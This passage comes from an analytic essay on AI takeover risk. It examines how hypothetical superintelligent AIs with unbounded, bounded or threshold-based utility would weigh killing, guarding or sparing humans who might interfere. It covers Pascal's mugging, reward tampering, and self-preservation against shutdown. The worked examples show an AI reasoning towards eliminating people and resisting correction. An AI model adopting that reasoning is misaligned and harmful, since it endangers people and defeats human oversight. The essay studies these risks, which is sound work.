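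The pull towards long shots is stronger if infinite payoffs are also possible. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff that is certain. They imagine a future society that has reached the limits of technology and is nearly sure that no infinite payoff exists. If its members had this preference, they would probably use almost all their resources to look for one, and never stop, even as they became steadily more certain that there was nothing to find. An AI in their position would use the universe mainly for research. It would never have resources to spare, and it would judge people almost entirely by whether they helped or hindered the search.

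### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the danger for an AI in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all threes, about 7.6 trillion levels high, and the stranger's number has one more arrow than that.

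Yudkowsky imagined an AI that used an approximation of Solomonoff induction, a formal method that gives simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability. That probability roughly halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses the hypothesis. This makes magic powers very improbable. But a program that computes 3↑↑↑↑3 is short, so the size of the threat hardly lowers its probability. Yudkowsky pointed out that if you multiply 3↑↑↑↑3 by a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, you still get more or less 3↑↑↑↑3.

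Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with numbers small enough to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day and thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the mugger can and will perform magic for him. The offer's expected value is therefore 100 happy days, so Pascal hands the wallet over. Bostrom makes Pascal's utility unbounded but the mugger's powers finite, so the result doesn't depend on the mathematics of infinity.

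The story also works without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and relies on realistic estimates of the chance that everyday actions could affect humanity's long-term future. An AI deciding what to do with eight billion people would find such chances everywhere.

People under guard might try mugging the AI. A prisoner could promise 3↑↑↑↑3 galaxies to anyone who spares humanity. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that if he took threats like this seriously, anybody could control him by naming a big enough number. An AI might regard that as human interference and want to silence people before they tried it. But silencing them would not solve its problem. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), the mugger points out that people can imagine that the next person they meet is secretly making such an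 offer. The AI could imagine the same of any object, such as a star or a stone.

### The threat from humans among other tiny chances

Jake, a philosophy student at Berkeley who studied fanaticism in AI systems, argued that superintelligences will be fanatical because they will follow instrumental rationality, which leads to fanaticism. A commenter replied that a superintelligence might have a bounded utility function, in which case the conclusion would not follow. Jake accepted that either was possible but was inclined to expect fanaticism, though he admitted that he could not substantiate this.

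Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a fanatical AI would kill humans. Such an AI would do anything to secure a one-in-a-billion opportunity as well as to remove a one-in-a-billion threat, and killing people might destroy such an opportunity.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that guarding people leaves a threat of about 10⁻¹⁰. Killing them safely then gains the AI about 10⁻¹⁰ × V. Now suppose the AI assigns a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ to living people someday leading it to a prize of 10¹⁰⁰ × V. Perhaps human brains have some property that the AI has not understood, or a more powerful being is watching how it treats its makers. Sparing people for this chance is worth 10⁶⁰ × V, which is 10⁷⁰ times the gain from killing them. The AI therefore keeps them alive and probably protects them with great care.

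But there may also be a hypothesis under which killing people leads to an equally large prize. If the AI considers that hypothesis 10% more likely than the other, it kills everyone. The outcome depends on which of two extremely small probabilities is slightly larger, and the original threat has no effect.

### Sums that never settle

An AI that could estimate every such number perfectly might still be unable to choose. The oldest illustration is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected utility is

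½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no finite total. The game is therefore better than any of its own results, since each result is finite. Beckstead and Thomas describe a player who has finished one game and can swap the winnings for another. The player would always swap, whatever the first game paid, although there is no reason to think that the second game is better. They also show that a reckless agent will probably prefer any chance of playing a game like this to any finite payoff. If an AI thinks it might face such a game whether or not it kills people, both options have infinite expected utility, and the rule cannot rank them.

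The game also poses a problem for a defence of fanaticism described in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, which has two premises. The first is that improving some outcomes of a gamble without changing their probabilities improves the gamble. The second is that uncertainty about distant events which an agent cannot affect should not change its choice. If the second premise applies to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, the two conflict. Together they then imply that two St Petersburg games on different planets are better than two games that have the same odds but each pay one unit less. But the coin tosses can be linked so that both pairs have the same total payoff in every case. The argument survives only if its second premise is limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

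A natural remedy is to make the AI more sceptical of larger promises, as Hiller and Hasan's Pascal does. He sets the chance of receiving x days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), so every promise is worth less than a millionth of a day. He then weights the value of each promise by how likely he thinks the mugger is to make it, and the sum is almost nothing. The mugger responds that for any promise of x days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise. Each term in the sum is now close to a millionth of a day, and there are infinitely many terms, so the sum grows forever. Pascal thinks the colleagues are almost certainly imaginary and divides the sum by 1,000 quadrillion, but it still grows forever. He can fix this by making his scepticism increase exponentially with the size of the promise. The mugger replies that Pascal's only reason for choosing the new formula is that it lets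 him keep his wallet.

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the puzzle with Yudkowsky, proved in 2007 that no formula of this kind can work for a large class of agents. These agents give a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits their observations, and the probabilities never fall below some positive computable function, meaning one that a computer could calculate. If such an agent's utility is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every action is undefined. This is because the largest number that programs can produce eventually grows faster with their length than any computable function, while the probabilities fall no faster than a computable function. Probability times utility therefore does not shrink towards zero, so the sum does not converge.

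De Blanc's theorem does not cover an agent whose probabilities fall faster than any computable function, or one that rules out some computable hypotheses entirely. A real machine also could not add up an infinite list, so it would have to stop somewhere, perhaps by ignoring programs above a certain length. But its decision whether to kill people could then depend on the largest prize just inside the cut-off, and installing more memory might reverse that decision by letting the machine consider slightly longer programs.

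People can refuse to act on this kind of calculation. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people may set decision theory aside when it gives bad results, and that they managed without it for most of history. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would have this option, because a computer does not check whether its instructions are sensible before running them. That worry best fits a machine whose programmers wrote the decision rule explicitly. An AI that learned its behaviour from people might also have learned to ignore muggers, but then it would not be maximizing an unbounded utility.

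So unbounded utility suggests that an AI would put enormous effort into remote possibilities, and that small changes in its beliefs could abruptly change how it treats people. It does not by itself imply that the AI would kill people or that it would spare them.

### Would the remote possibilities cancel?

A good reply is that the AI has plenty of evidence that humans can interfere. They have built weapons and computers, and in all likelihood they built the AI. The AI has no evidence that human brains could make unlimited computation possible, or that killing everyone would. If it has no reason to favour either idea, perhaps it should give them equal weight. They would then cancel, and its choice would depend on the ordinary one-in-a-billion threat of interference.

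A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the same case about the mugger. Typing "QWERTYUIOP" might conceivably cause vast suffering in some world outside ours, but it is just as likely to prevent it, so nobody needs to avoid typing it. Another reader answered that the mugger is different because he has made a threat, and people keep their word more often than they would by chance. Any evidence, however weak, stops the two possibilities from cancelling out. Hiller and Hasan accept cancelling as a solution, but only if many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned await someone who refuses the mugger.

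The ordinary threat decides the AI's choice only if the probabilities on each side are almost exactly equal. In the example with prizes of 10¹⁰⁰ × V, they must differ by less than 10⁻¹¹⁰. Since the probabilities are themselves about 10⁻⁴⁰, they must agree to one part in 10⁷⁰. Tarsney notes that if history is very sensitive to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. An AI with unbounded utility would care about the small difference between those chances, even though it can be ignored for most purposes.

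Even exact matching is not enough if the list of possibilities is infinite, because the total can depend on the order of the list. For example, grouping the terms of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … gives 0, while grouping them as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … gives 1. The AI would need some reason to pair the possibilities in one way rather than another.

It could avoid adding them up by comparing its options case by case. Beckstead and Thomas mention the philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than St Petersburg. Both games have infinite expected utility, but Petrograd is clearly better. Similarly, if killing people removed an ordinary threat and made no difference to any exotic prize, the AI could see that killing was better without working out either total. But this works only if people are completely irrelevant to every exotic prize and the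 AI is certain of it.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) considers a different response, where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. An AI that took this advice might treat its estimates of 10⁻⁴⁰ as mostly noise and shrink them. But if it shrank every estimate by the same factor, some prize would still be large enough to overcome the correction.

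The reply is stronger if it does not depend on cancelling. An AI that people have switched off cannot collect an exotic prize, so human interference threatens those prizes as well as the known universe. Beckstead and Thomas similarly suggest that whatever helps humanity's descendants flourish will probably also put them in the best position to find an infinite payoff, if there is one. Suppose all the exotic prizes are the same size. Killing guarded people then protects the AI from a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of losing the prizes, and sparing people is better only if the chance that the AI will need them, given exotic physics, is greater than that. The size of the prize no longer affects the choice, so the AI only has to compare two ordinary small probabilities. It might reasonably conclude that people are more likely to build a rival than to be indispensable.

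If utility has no upper limit, the prizes need not be the same size. A hypothesis under which the AI needs living people might be 10²⁰ times less probable than the others but offer a prize 10⁵⁰ times larger. That prize would outweigh the threat, until the AI thought of an even larger one that required killing them.

Like the resource maximizer, this AI has a reason to wait, because it cannot undo killing people. If it never became certain that they were useless, it could go on guarding them indefinitely, just as the infinity-obsessed society never gives up its research. But frozen embryos and brain scans might preserve most of what the AI could need from people, and unlike living people, they could not build a rival.

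## An AI with a limited goal

An AI with unbounded utility can always imagine an outcome valuable enough to outweigh everything else. Bounded utility rules that out, but an AI with bounded utility could still have reason to guard against a one-in-a-billion threat. If it is already close to its maximum utility, it has a lot to lose, and because it can gain little more, it has almost no better use for its resources than protecting what it has.

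### The red car

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. They think it could still use extra energy to become ever more certain that the car was red and to build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

An AI with apparently modest goals might want the whole universe for any of three reasons. One of its goals might never be fully satisfied, it might never be certain that it had achieved a goal, or it might want to defend something until the end of time. An AI with something to defend would have reason to gather matter and build fortifications in case aliens arrived millions of years later.

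An AI with many goals will still want more resources if even one of those goals can never be fully satisfied. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but few people stockpile oxygen once they have enough. The same diver may also want to make the world better, and may never run out of improvements to make. Similarly, if an AI can satisfy ninety-nine of its goals with one power station, but its hundredth always benefits from more resources, it will use the rest of the universe for the hundredth. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have messy and complicated goals, which makes it more likely that at least one will be hard to satisfy.

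Having many goals wouldn't necessarily make an AI more moderate. People seldom check the front door a thousand times, because time spent on one goal is time taken from the others. But competing goals only affect how an AI divides its resources. They don't give it a reason to leave any unused, unless one of the goals conflicts with using them, as a wish to preserve wild places would.

### Never quite certain

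Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if the car is red and 0 if it is not. Its expected utility is then the probability that the car is red. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of a pink car to show why this leads to extreme behaviour. The AI prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and would prefer a 0.99999 chance to either. If each small improvement takes more energy, and the AI has no other use for energy, it will use all the energy it can get.

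Bostrom made the same point in his book *Superintelligence* with an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still some chance that it hallucinated the paperclips or has false memories of making them. It loses nothing it values by counting them again, so it keeps building equipment to check its work. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives a version with only ten paperclips, where the AI still keeps checking because it is unsure of its own senses and memory.

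A deadline helps only a little. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* supposes that the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" has until 1 p.m. to fill a cauldron. The broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. The goal covers a small space and a short time, and it can be fully satisfied. But the broomstick follows Cromwell's rule, under which no factual claim is treated as completely certain. Its cameras might be faulty, so it keeps adding buckets of water until the workshop floods. The deadline limits how long this goes on, but nothing in the goal forbids the broomstick from destroying the world after 1 p.m.

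An AI that wanted the car to stay red forever would have no deadline and would take a one-in-a-billion threat from humans seriously. Any probability p that someone will repaint the car lowers its expected utility by p. It would give up a galaxy to remove that risk, since a galaxy is useful to it only for protecting the car. Like the resource maximizer, though, it might prefer to guard people if attacking them would put the car in more danger.

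The same reasoning could keep the AI from trying to take over. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure that the car will stay red. Seizing power could raise its expected utility by at most a millionth. If the attempt has a 1% chance of failing, and people would respond to a failed attempt by shutting the AI down and scrapping the car, it should not try. A resource maximizer that controlled one warehouse would accept those odds, because success would bring it far more resources than it had. But the car-painting AI loses this reason for restraint once it can take over safely.

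### An agent that protects its reward

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a related argument about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. Cohen and Hutter's article about the paper, republished by The Decoder, describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the program, or agent, receives it as its reward.

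The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number that the camera saw, so it has two explanations for them. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the agent learns to control what the camera sees. In its best possible future, the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce those risks a little further. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave people no energy to live on.

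Each reward has a maximum of 1, but the agent can still gain by making its future rewards more certain. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host suggested that the agent could just shut people out and show its camera pieces of paper. Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. He said that if the agent could raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would do so, because nothing in its goal makes using energy bad.

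The host also asked why the agent would not just change the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen answered that it would still have to stop people from changing the cell back or shutting the agent down the next day. Tampering therefore gives the agent more reason to worry about people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even the possibility of future tampering would give an AI strong reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people in the meantime.

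The argument has six assumptions. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen explained how several of them could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent guesses where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would | A narrow task may not require any such guessing |
| It plans rationally and sees the value of gathering information | Cohen has deliberately designed an agent that does not |
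| It does not start out nearly certain that reward comes from the box | A chess program would find winning at chess a far simpler explanation than a computer on Earth |
| It can test its guesses without giving up much reward | For an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, a test uses up too much of the time that matters |
| Its possible actions include some way to take over the world | An agent and its operator could work in a sealed room, with no rewards after the operator leaves |
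| It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | Cohen considers this one clear and gives no exception |

Alex Turner challenges the idea that trained agents will want reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning with large neural networks will not make reward an agent's main goal. In his view, reward shapes how an agent thinks, but the agent need not value it. In 2023, he added a note limiting the argument to methods that reinforce successful behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan.

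Cohen replied in the interview that an agent is unlikely to collect far more reward than any person could unless it tries to. He also argued that an agent that has to learn new tasks needs some observation to tell it what counts as success, such as a score or a user saying "that's great". The observation reaches the agent through some physical channel, which a capable agent could interfere with. The hosts raised the example of evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making most of them care about it. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and could not prepare people for sperm banks before they existed, whereas a training algorithm can test an agent in imagined situations.

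Turner's objection seems strong against the claim that every trained agent will try to seize its reward, but it does little to show that a bounded AI would ignore humans. An AI that wants a red car and doesn't care about reward still has something to protect. The more doubtful assumptions are that it will maximize expected utility precisely and care about the distant future. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing informal and mathematical arguments that the difficulty of shutting down AI poses an existential risk need substantial further assumptions and evidence.

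### How much a bounded AI would pay for safety

The car is either red or not, but most things come in amounts. Suppose that an AI's utility levels off as its resources grow, like the galaxy collector's, but follows the formula

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/s)

where x is the amount of resources it holds and s is a constant that determines how quickly it satiates. With resources of s, its utility is about 0.63, and with 5s, it is about 0.993. If it holds 50s, it is below its maximum by only exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²².

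This AI loses very little by giving up some of its resources. A trillionth of 50s is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ × s, and giving that up costs about

5 × 10⁻¹¹ × exp(−50) ≈ 10⁻³²

of utility. Losing everything would cost almost exactly 1. The AI would therefore give up a trillionth of its resources to remove even a 10⁻³¹ chance of losing everything. An AI with linear utility, scaled so that its present holdings are also worth 1, would lose 10⁻¹² of utility by making the same payment. It would pay only if the chance of losing everything were above 10⁻¹².

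To avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, the linear AI would give up at most a billionth of its resources, while the bounded AI would give up about 59%. If the bounded AI kept only 21s of its 50s, its utility would still be less than a billionth below the maximum, so it would give up the other 29s to remove the risk. Economists call this risk aversion, and it is why people pay more for insurance than they get back in claims on average.

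The smallest of these numbers may not make a difference in a real machine. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² to exactly 1, so a computer that stored utility directly would miss a threat of 10⁻³¹ but still detect a threat of one in a billion. It could avoid the rounding by storing how far its utility was below the maximum.

The bound does end fanaticism about gains. Once the AI has 50s, no prize can add more than 2 × 10⁻²² to its utility, even if the prize is 3↑↑↑↑3 galaxies, so a mugger who promises galaxies will get nothing from the AI. But a mugger who threatens to destroy everything the AI has could still extract a trillionth of it, provided the AI thinks the threat has more than about one chance in 10³² of being real. Threatening a larger loss would no longer help the mugger, because the AI has nothing more to lose.

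All of this depends on the AI having far more than s. If s is a thousand galaxies and the AI has only one, a second galaxy is worth 99.9% as much to it as the first, so at that stage it will behave much like a resource maximizer. A bound that the AI could approach only by using most of the universe would do little to protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point without the mathematics when they warn that an AI that can be satisfied may not be easy to satisfy.

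### Losing a part and losing everything

The AI worries so much about losing everything because its utility falls steeply when it has few resources left. It hardly notices smaller losses. If interference took a tenth of its resources, it would still have 45s, and its utility would fall by

exp(−45) − exp(−50) ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁰

A one-in-a-billion chance of that loss reduces its expected utility by about 3 × 10⁻²⁹. The table compares this with larger losses and with an AI whose utility is linear.

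| Share of resources at risk | Bounded AI's loss of utility | Expected loss at one in a billion | Linear AI's expected loss at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Half | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Nine-tenths | 0.007 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Everything | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

Now suppose both AIs also care slightly about people, so that human survival adds 10⁻²⁰ to each AI's utility. The bounded AI would spare people even if doing so carried a one-in-three chance of losing a tenth of its resources. But it would kill them to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, since 10⁻⁹ is a hundred billion times greater than 10⁻²⁰. At those same odds, it would kill them only if it stood to lose more than about half its resources. The linear AI would kill them in every row of the table.

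The bounded AI's treatment of people therefore depends on what they could do to it. It would hardly mind if they built a rival that settled for a tenth of the universe, but it would care almost as much as it could if they built one that wanted everything and might win. The difference matters little to the linear AI, which loses only ten times as much in the second case.

Early in a takeover, most threats would probably endanger everything the AI had, because all its machines would be on Earth. Later, it could divide its resources between distant places. Suppose it has three equal strongholds, and people have an independent one-in-ten-million chance of destroying each. Allowing for the loss of one, two or all three, the expected loss of utility is about 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is less than the AI's regard for people. It would therefore spare them, even though the chance of losing each stronghold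 is a hundred times greater than one in a billion. However, the chances may not be independent, because a rival AI that could defeat one stronghold might use the same method on the others.

The bound also makes it much easier for people to survive the AI's expansion. Greenblatt estimated that leaving the Earth intact would lose an AI about a billionth of the resources it could reach. For the linear AI, that loss is as strong a reason to kill people as a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. For the bounded AI with resources of 50s, the loss lowers utility by only about 10⁻²⁹, and a regard for people of 10⁻²⁰ is a billion times larger. This AI would be far more likely to kill people to prevent interference than to take the Earth's resources.

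A larger universe would not change this. The bounded AI can lose at most 1, however many galaxies are within reach, whereas enough extra galaxies can outweigh a linear AI's fixed regard for people. Even if the bounded AI saw a one-in-a-billion chance that people would cause it a total loss, its expected loss would be only 10⁻⁹, so a regard worth 10⁻⁸ would be enough to protect them.

### What else the AI would need

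Bounding an AI's goal cannot by itself make the AI leave people alive, because the bound gives their lives no value. In the worked example, the AI spares people because it values them slightly and the threat they pose is either partial or has a probability smaller than the value it places on them. If it placed no value on them, it would spare them only if killing them put more at risk than it protected, or if they were useful to it. Different goals and decision rules could also remove the motive to eliminate tiny threats.

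One way to limit a goal is to give it a short time horizon. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour of reward would take over the world, since an hour is not long enough. But the goal has to end when its designers intend. Cohen pointed out in the interview that an agent might break the clock after an hour and a half and never get the signal to stop, so the designers would need to ask how long it takes to break a clock. A goal of doing something "as soon as possible" would be worse, because after finishing, the AI could spend forever making sure that it had finished.

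Another possibility is a rule for when the AI should stop. Arbital suggests that the broomstick could accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It would then fill the cauldron and stop, because adding more buckets would not make the plan any more acceptable. An AI with this rule and a 99% chance of success would have no reason to kill people to raise that chance by one part in a billion. Every part of the AI would need such a rule, though, including any internal process that optimized its memory use.

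The rule removes the AI's reason to go to extremes but doesn't forbid them. A plan that kills everyone and succeeds with a probability of 0.99999999 also passes the test. Arbital therefore combines a small goal that the AI can clearly achieve, a penalty for side effects and some limit on how hard the AI searches for the best plan. The limit matters partly because an AI might otherwise go to extremes to reduce its side effects to zero. Jessica Taylor's proposed "quantilizer" limits the search by choosing at random among, say, the top 1% of outcomes instead of aiming for the best.

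Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could train a highly capable AI to hold back in this way. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that penalizing an AI for working too hard on practice problems would produce only a superficial fix. They suspect that a mind that tries to change the world in some direction is simpler than one that tries to change it a little and then stop. They present this as a lesson from past research and offer no experiment that tests it on a superintelligence. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they add that a disposition to hold back might not last. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is more hopeful about working with AI preferences that are easy to satisfy.

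An AI that ignored the threat could still kill people by accident. If it needed only a few solar systems, it would probably mine the Earth first, because it would start there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to people destroying chimpanzee habitat because they want land and timber, not because they have anything against chimpanzees. A penalty for side effects would prevent this if the penalty counted human deaths. A regard for people as small as 10⁻²⁰ would also prevent it if the AI already had its 50s. Before then, saving the Earth would mean giving up a much larger share of its resources.

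## An AI that treats tiny probabilities as zero

An AI that is close to its maximum utility will still give up a great deal to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, unless it treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in a million, it gives nothing to a mugger who promises 3↑↑↑↑3 galaxies, and it can stop defending its red car once the chance of a repaint falls below the threshold. It also ignores a one-in-a-billion threat from humans. But it ignores small risks that might have made it hesitate to attack, too, and a risk that is tiny for one year or one person can be large over many years or many people.

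### From Bernoulli to Monton

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring small probabilities as an answer to the St Petersburg game, which has no finite expected utility. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) quotes his view that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Suppose a player ignores probabilities below one in a million. The probability that the first head comes on the nineteenth toss is about 1.9 in a million, and for the twentieth it is about 0.95 in a million, so the player ignores every result after the nineteenth. Each of the first nineteen results adds one unit of expected utility, so the game is worth about 19 units to this player.

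The two French thresholds came from death rates. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 was the difference between the chances of dying within a day at age 47 and at age 37.

The philosophers Nicholas Smith, in 2014, and Bradley Monton, in 2019, defended the idea again. According to Kosonen, Monton thinks people ought to ignore very small probabilities, while Smith thinks only that they may. Monton leaves the threshold to each individual, and his own is about one in two quadrillion because he treats fifty tails in a row as negligible. Smith lets the threshold vary between situations and suggests that it might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

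One in a billion is roughly the chance of flipping thirty tails in a row. Buffon and Condorcet would have ignored a probability that small, but it is about two million times Monton's threshold, so an AI that used his threshold would still take the threat from humans into account. An AI that followed Smith might also have to consider the threat if it recognized only finitely many possible outcomes.

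Stated exactly, the simplest version of the rule sets every probability below the threshold t to zero, scales up the others so that they add up to 1, and then maximizes expected utility:

EUₜ = (sum of p × u for outcomes with p ≥ t) / (sum of p for the same outcomes)

### Risks the AI no longer sees

If the resource maximizer adopts this rule with a threshold of one in a million, ignoring people has an expected loss of zero, however much the AI stands to lose. Guarding or killing them would still use a trillionth of its resources, so the AI leaves them alone as long as their existence takes nothing from it.

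The AI would still give up some resources by sparing people, though. Greenblatt estimates that leaving the Earth intact might lose it around a billionth of the resources it could reach. That loss is certain, so the threshold doesn't remove it. The table adds it to the earlier figures for ignoring people, guarding against them and launching a risky attack, all as shares of everything the AI could gain.

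| Option | Certain loss | Chance of losing everything | Expected loss | Loss after applying the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the threat | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Guard | 1.001 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.101 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Kill, with a risky attack | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |

In this example, an ordinary maximizer guards people instead of killing them, because attacking is about nine times worse for it. The AI with a threshold treats the risk from humans as zero, but it kills them for the Earth's resources because it also ignores the one-in-a-hundred-million chance that the attack would go disastrously wrong. An ordinary maximizer would attack only if the risk of disaster were below about 1.1 in a billion, while the AI with a threshold would attack at any risk below one in a million.

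Ignoring tiny probabilities could also lead an AI to harm people even if it valued their lives highly. Suppose it wants to run a useful experiment that has a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone. It treats that chance as zero and runs the experiment. If it runs a million such experiments, judging each one separately, there is about a 39% chance that one of them kills everyone.

### One threat or many

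The experiments raise the question of what the AI should count as a single possibility. Suppose people have a one-in-a-billion chance of interfering each year, independently of other years. The chance that they interfere at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ.

| Period the AI considers | Chance of interference | With a threshold of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10⁻⁹ | Ignored |
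| A thousand years | Just under 10⁻⁶ | Counted from the following year |
| A million years | About 0.1% | Counted |
| A billion years | About 63% | Counted |

Two AIs can agree about every fact and still act differently because they consider different lengths of time. One that reconsiders the risk each year never finds a reason to act, but one that makes a single decision for the next billion years expects people to interfere, so it guards or kills them. With shorter periods, an AI can overlook even serious threats. If people had a 1% chance of interfering each year, the chance in any half-hour would be about six in ten million, and an AI that considered each half-hour separately would ignore it.

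The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised a related objection to thresholds, about repeated choices. According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This sensible advice would stop the AI from running its million experiments, but it would also make the AI add up the threat from humans over all the years it might leave them alive.

The total chance of interference depends on how quickly the yearly chance falls as the AI spreads through the galaxies. If the yearly chance starts at one in a billion and falls by 1% a year, the total over all future time is about one in ten million, which the AI can still ignore. If it falls by 0.01% a year, the total is about one in 100,000, which is ten times the threshold. If one in a billion is instead the chance that people will ever interfere, that is already the total, and it is below the threshold.

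Splitting the threat by person has a similar effect. If each of eight billion people independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of bringing down the AI, there is about a 0.8% chance that somebody will. An AI that considered people one at a time would dismiss the threat from each of them, even if it would take the combined risk seriously. *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* makes a similar point about population ethics: discounting for each individual can give a different result from discounting for the whole population.

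The AI could also split the threat by method. Suppose people have a two-in-a-million chance of destroying it, divided equally between a rival AI, sabotage, a computer virus and nuclear weapons. Each method then has a one-in-two-million chance, which is below the AI's cutoff, so it ignores all four. Splitting the same threat into more methods makes each one less probable, so the AI is more likely to ignore the whole threat.

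Kosonen considers fixing this by treating two possibilities as different outcomes only if the agent prefers one to the other. The AI doesn't care which weapon destroys it, so the four methods become one outcome with a probability above the threshold. But a resource maximizer cares about every bit of matter, so losing 50.1% of its resources and losing 50.2% are still different outcomes. If the possible losses vary enough, each exact loss will again be too unlikely to count.

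Pruss (2022) describes an extreme case in which a lottery picks a whole number between −1 and some enormous N at random and pays that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, since only one result loses money, and it loses just one dollar. But the probability of each result is below the threshold, so the rule leaves the agent nothing to evaluate. The agent could lower its threshold until some results counted, but Kosonen points out that this wouldn't help with an ideal dart, which has zero probability of hitting any particular point on the board.

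*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes combining neighbouring outcomes before applying the threshold. This solves the problem in the lottery and dart cases. However, if the AI combines a total loss with enough slightly smaller losses, their combined probability may pass the threshold, and the AI would again be a threat to people. Its treatment of people would therefore depend on how wide it made the groups.

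### Outcomes, states and tails

Even when the AI has settled what counts as an outcome, ignoring unlikely outcomes can lead it to take a worse threat less seriously. Suppose it ignores any outcome with a chance below one in a million. People have a chance of 1.5 in a million of destroying a tenth of its resources, so it takes precautions. Then they improve their weapon, so that in half of those cases they would destroy all its resources. The smaller loss and the total loss now each have a chance of 0.75 in a million, so the AI ignores both and stops taking precautions.

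Kosonen shows the same fault with an example about money, using a threshold of 3%. The first option gives a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. The second is the same except that one percentage point of the chance of $10 becomes a chance of $100, so the chances are 49% and 2%. The rule ignores the $100 prize in both options and rescales the remaining probabilities. It then values the first option at about $5.05 and the second at $5, so it prefers the first, which is never better and sometimes worse. Using ignored outcomes to break ties would help when an agent can remove a tiny risk for free, but it doesn't help here because the two values aren't tied.

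Another version instead ignores the same unlikely states of the world for every option it compares. This avoids the mistake about the $100 prize but creates a new one. Kosonen demonstrates it with a random number generator, and the same problem can arise in the AI's choice about humans. Suppose there is a 0.75-in-a-million chance that people will build a successful rival and the same chance that their sabotage will succeed. Guarding stops only the sabotage, while killing stops both, carries no risk and uses slightly more resources than guarding.

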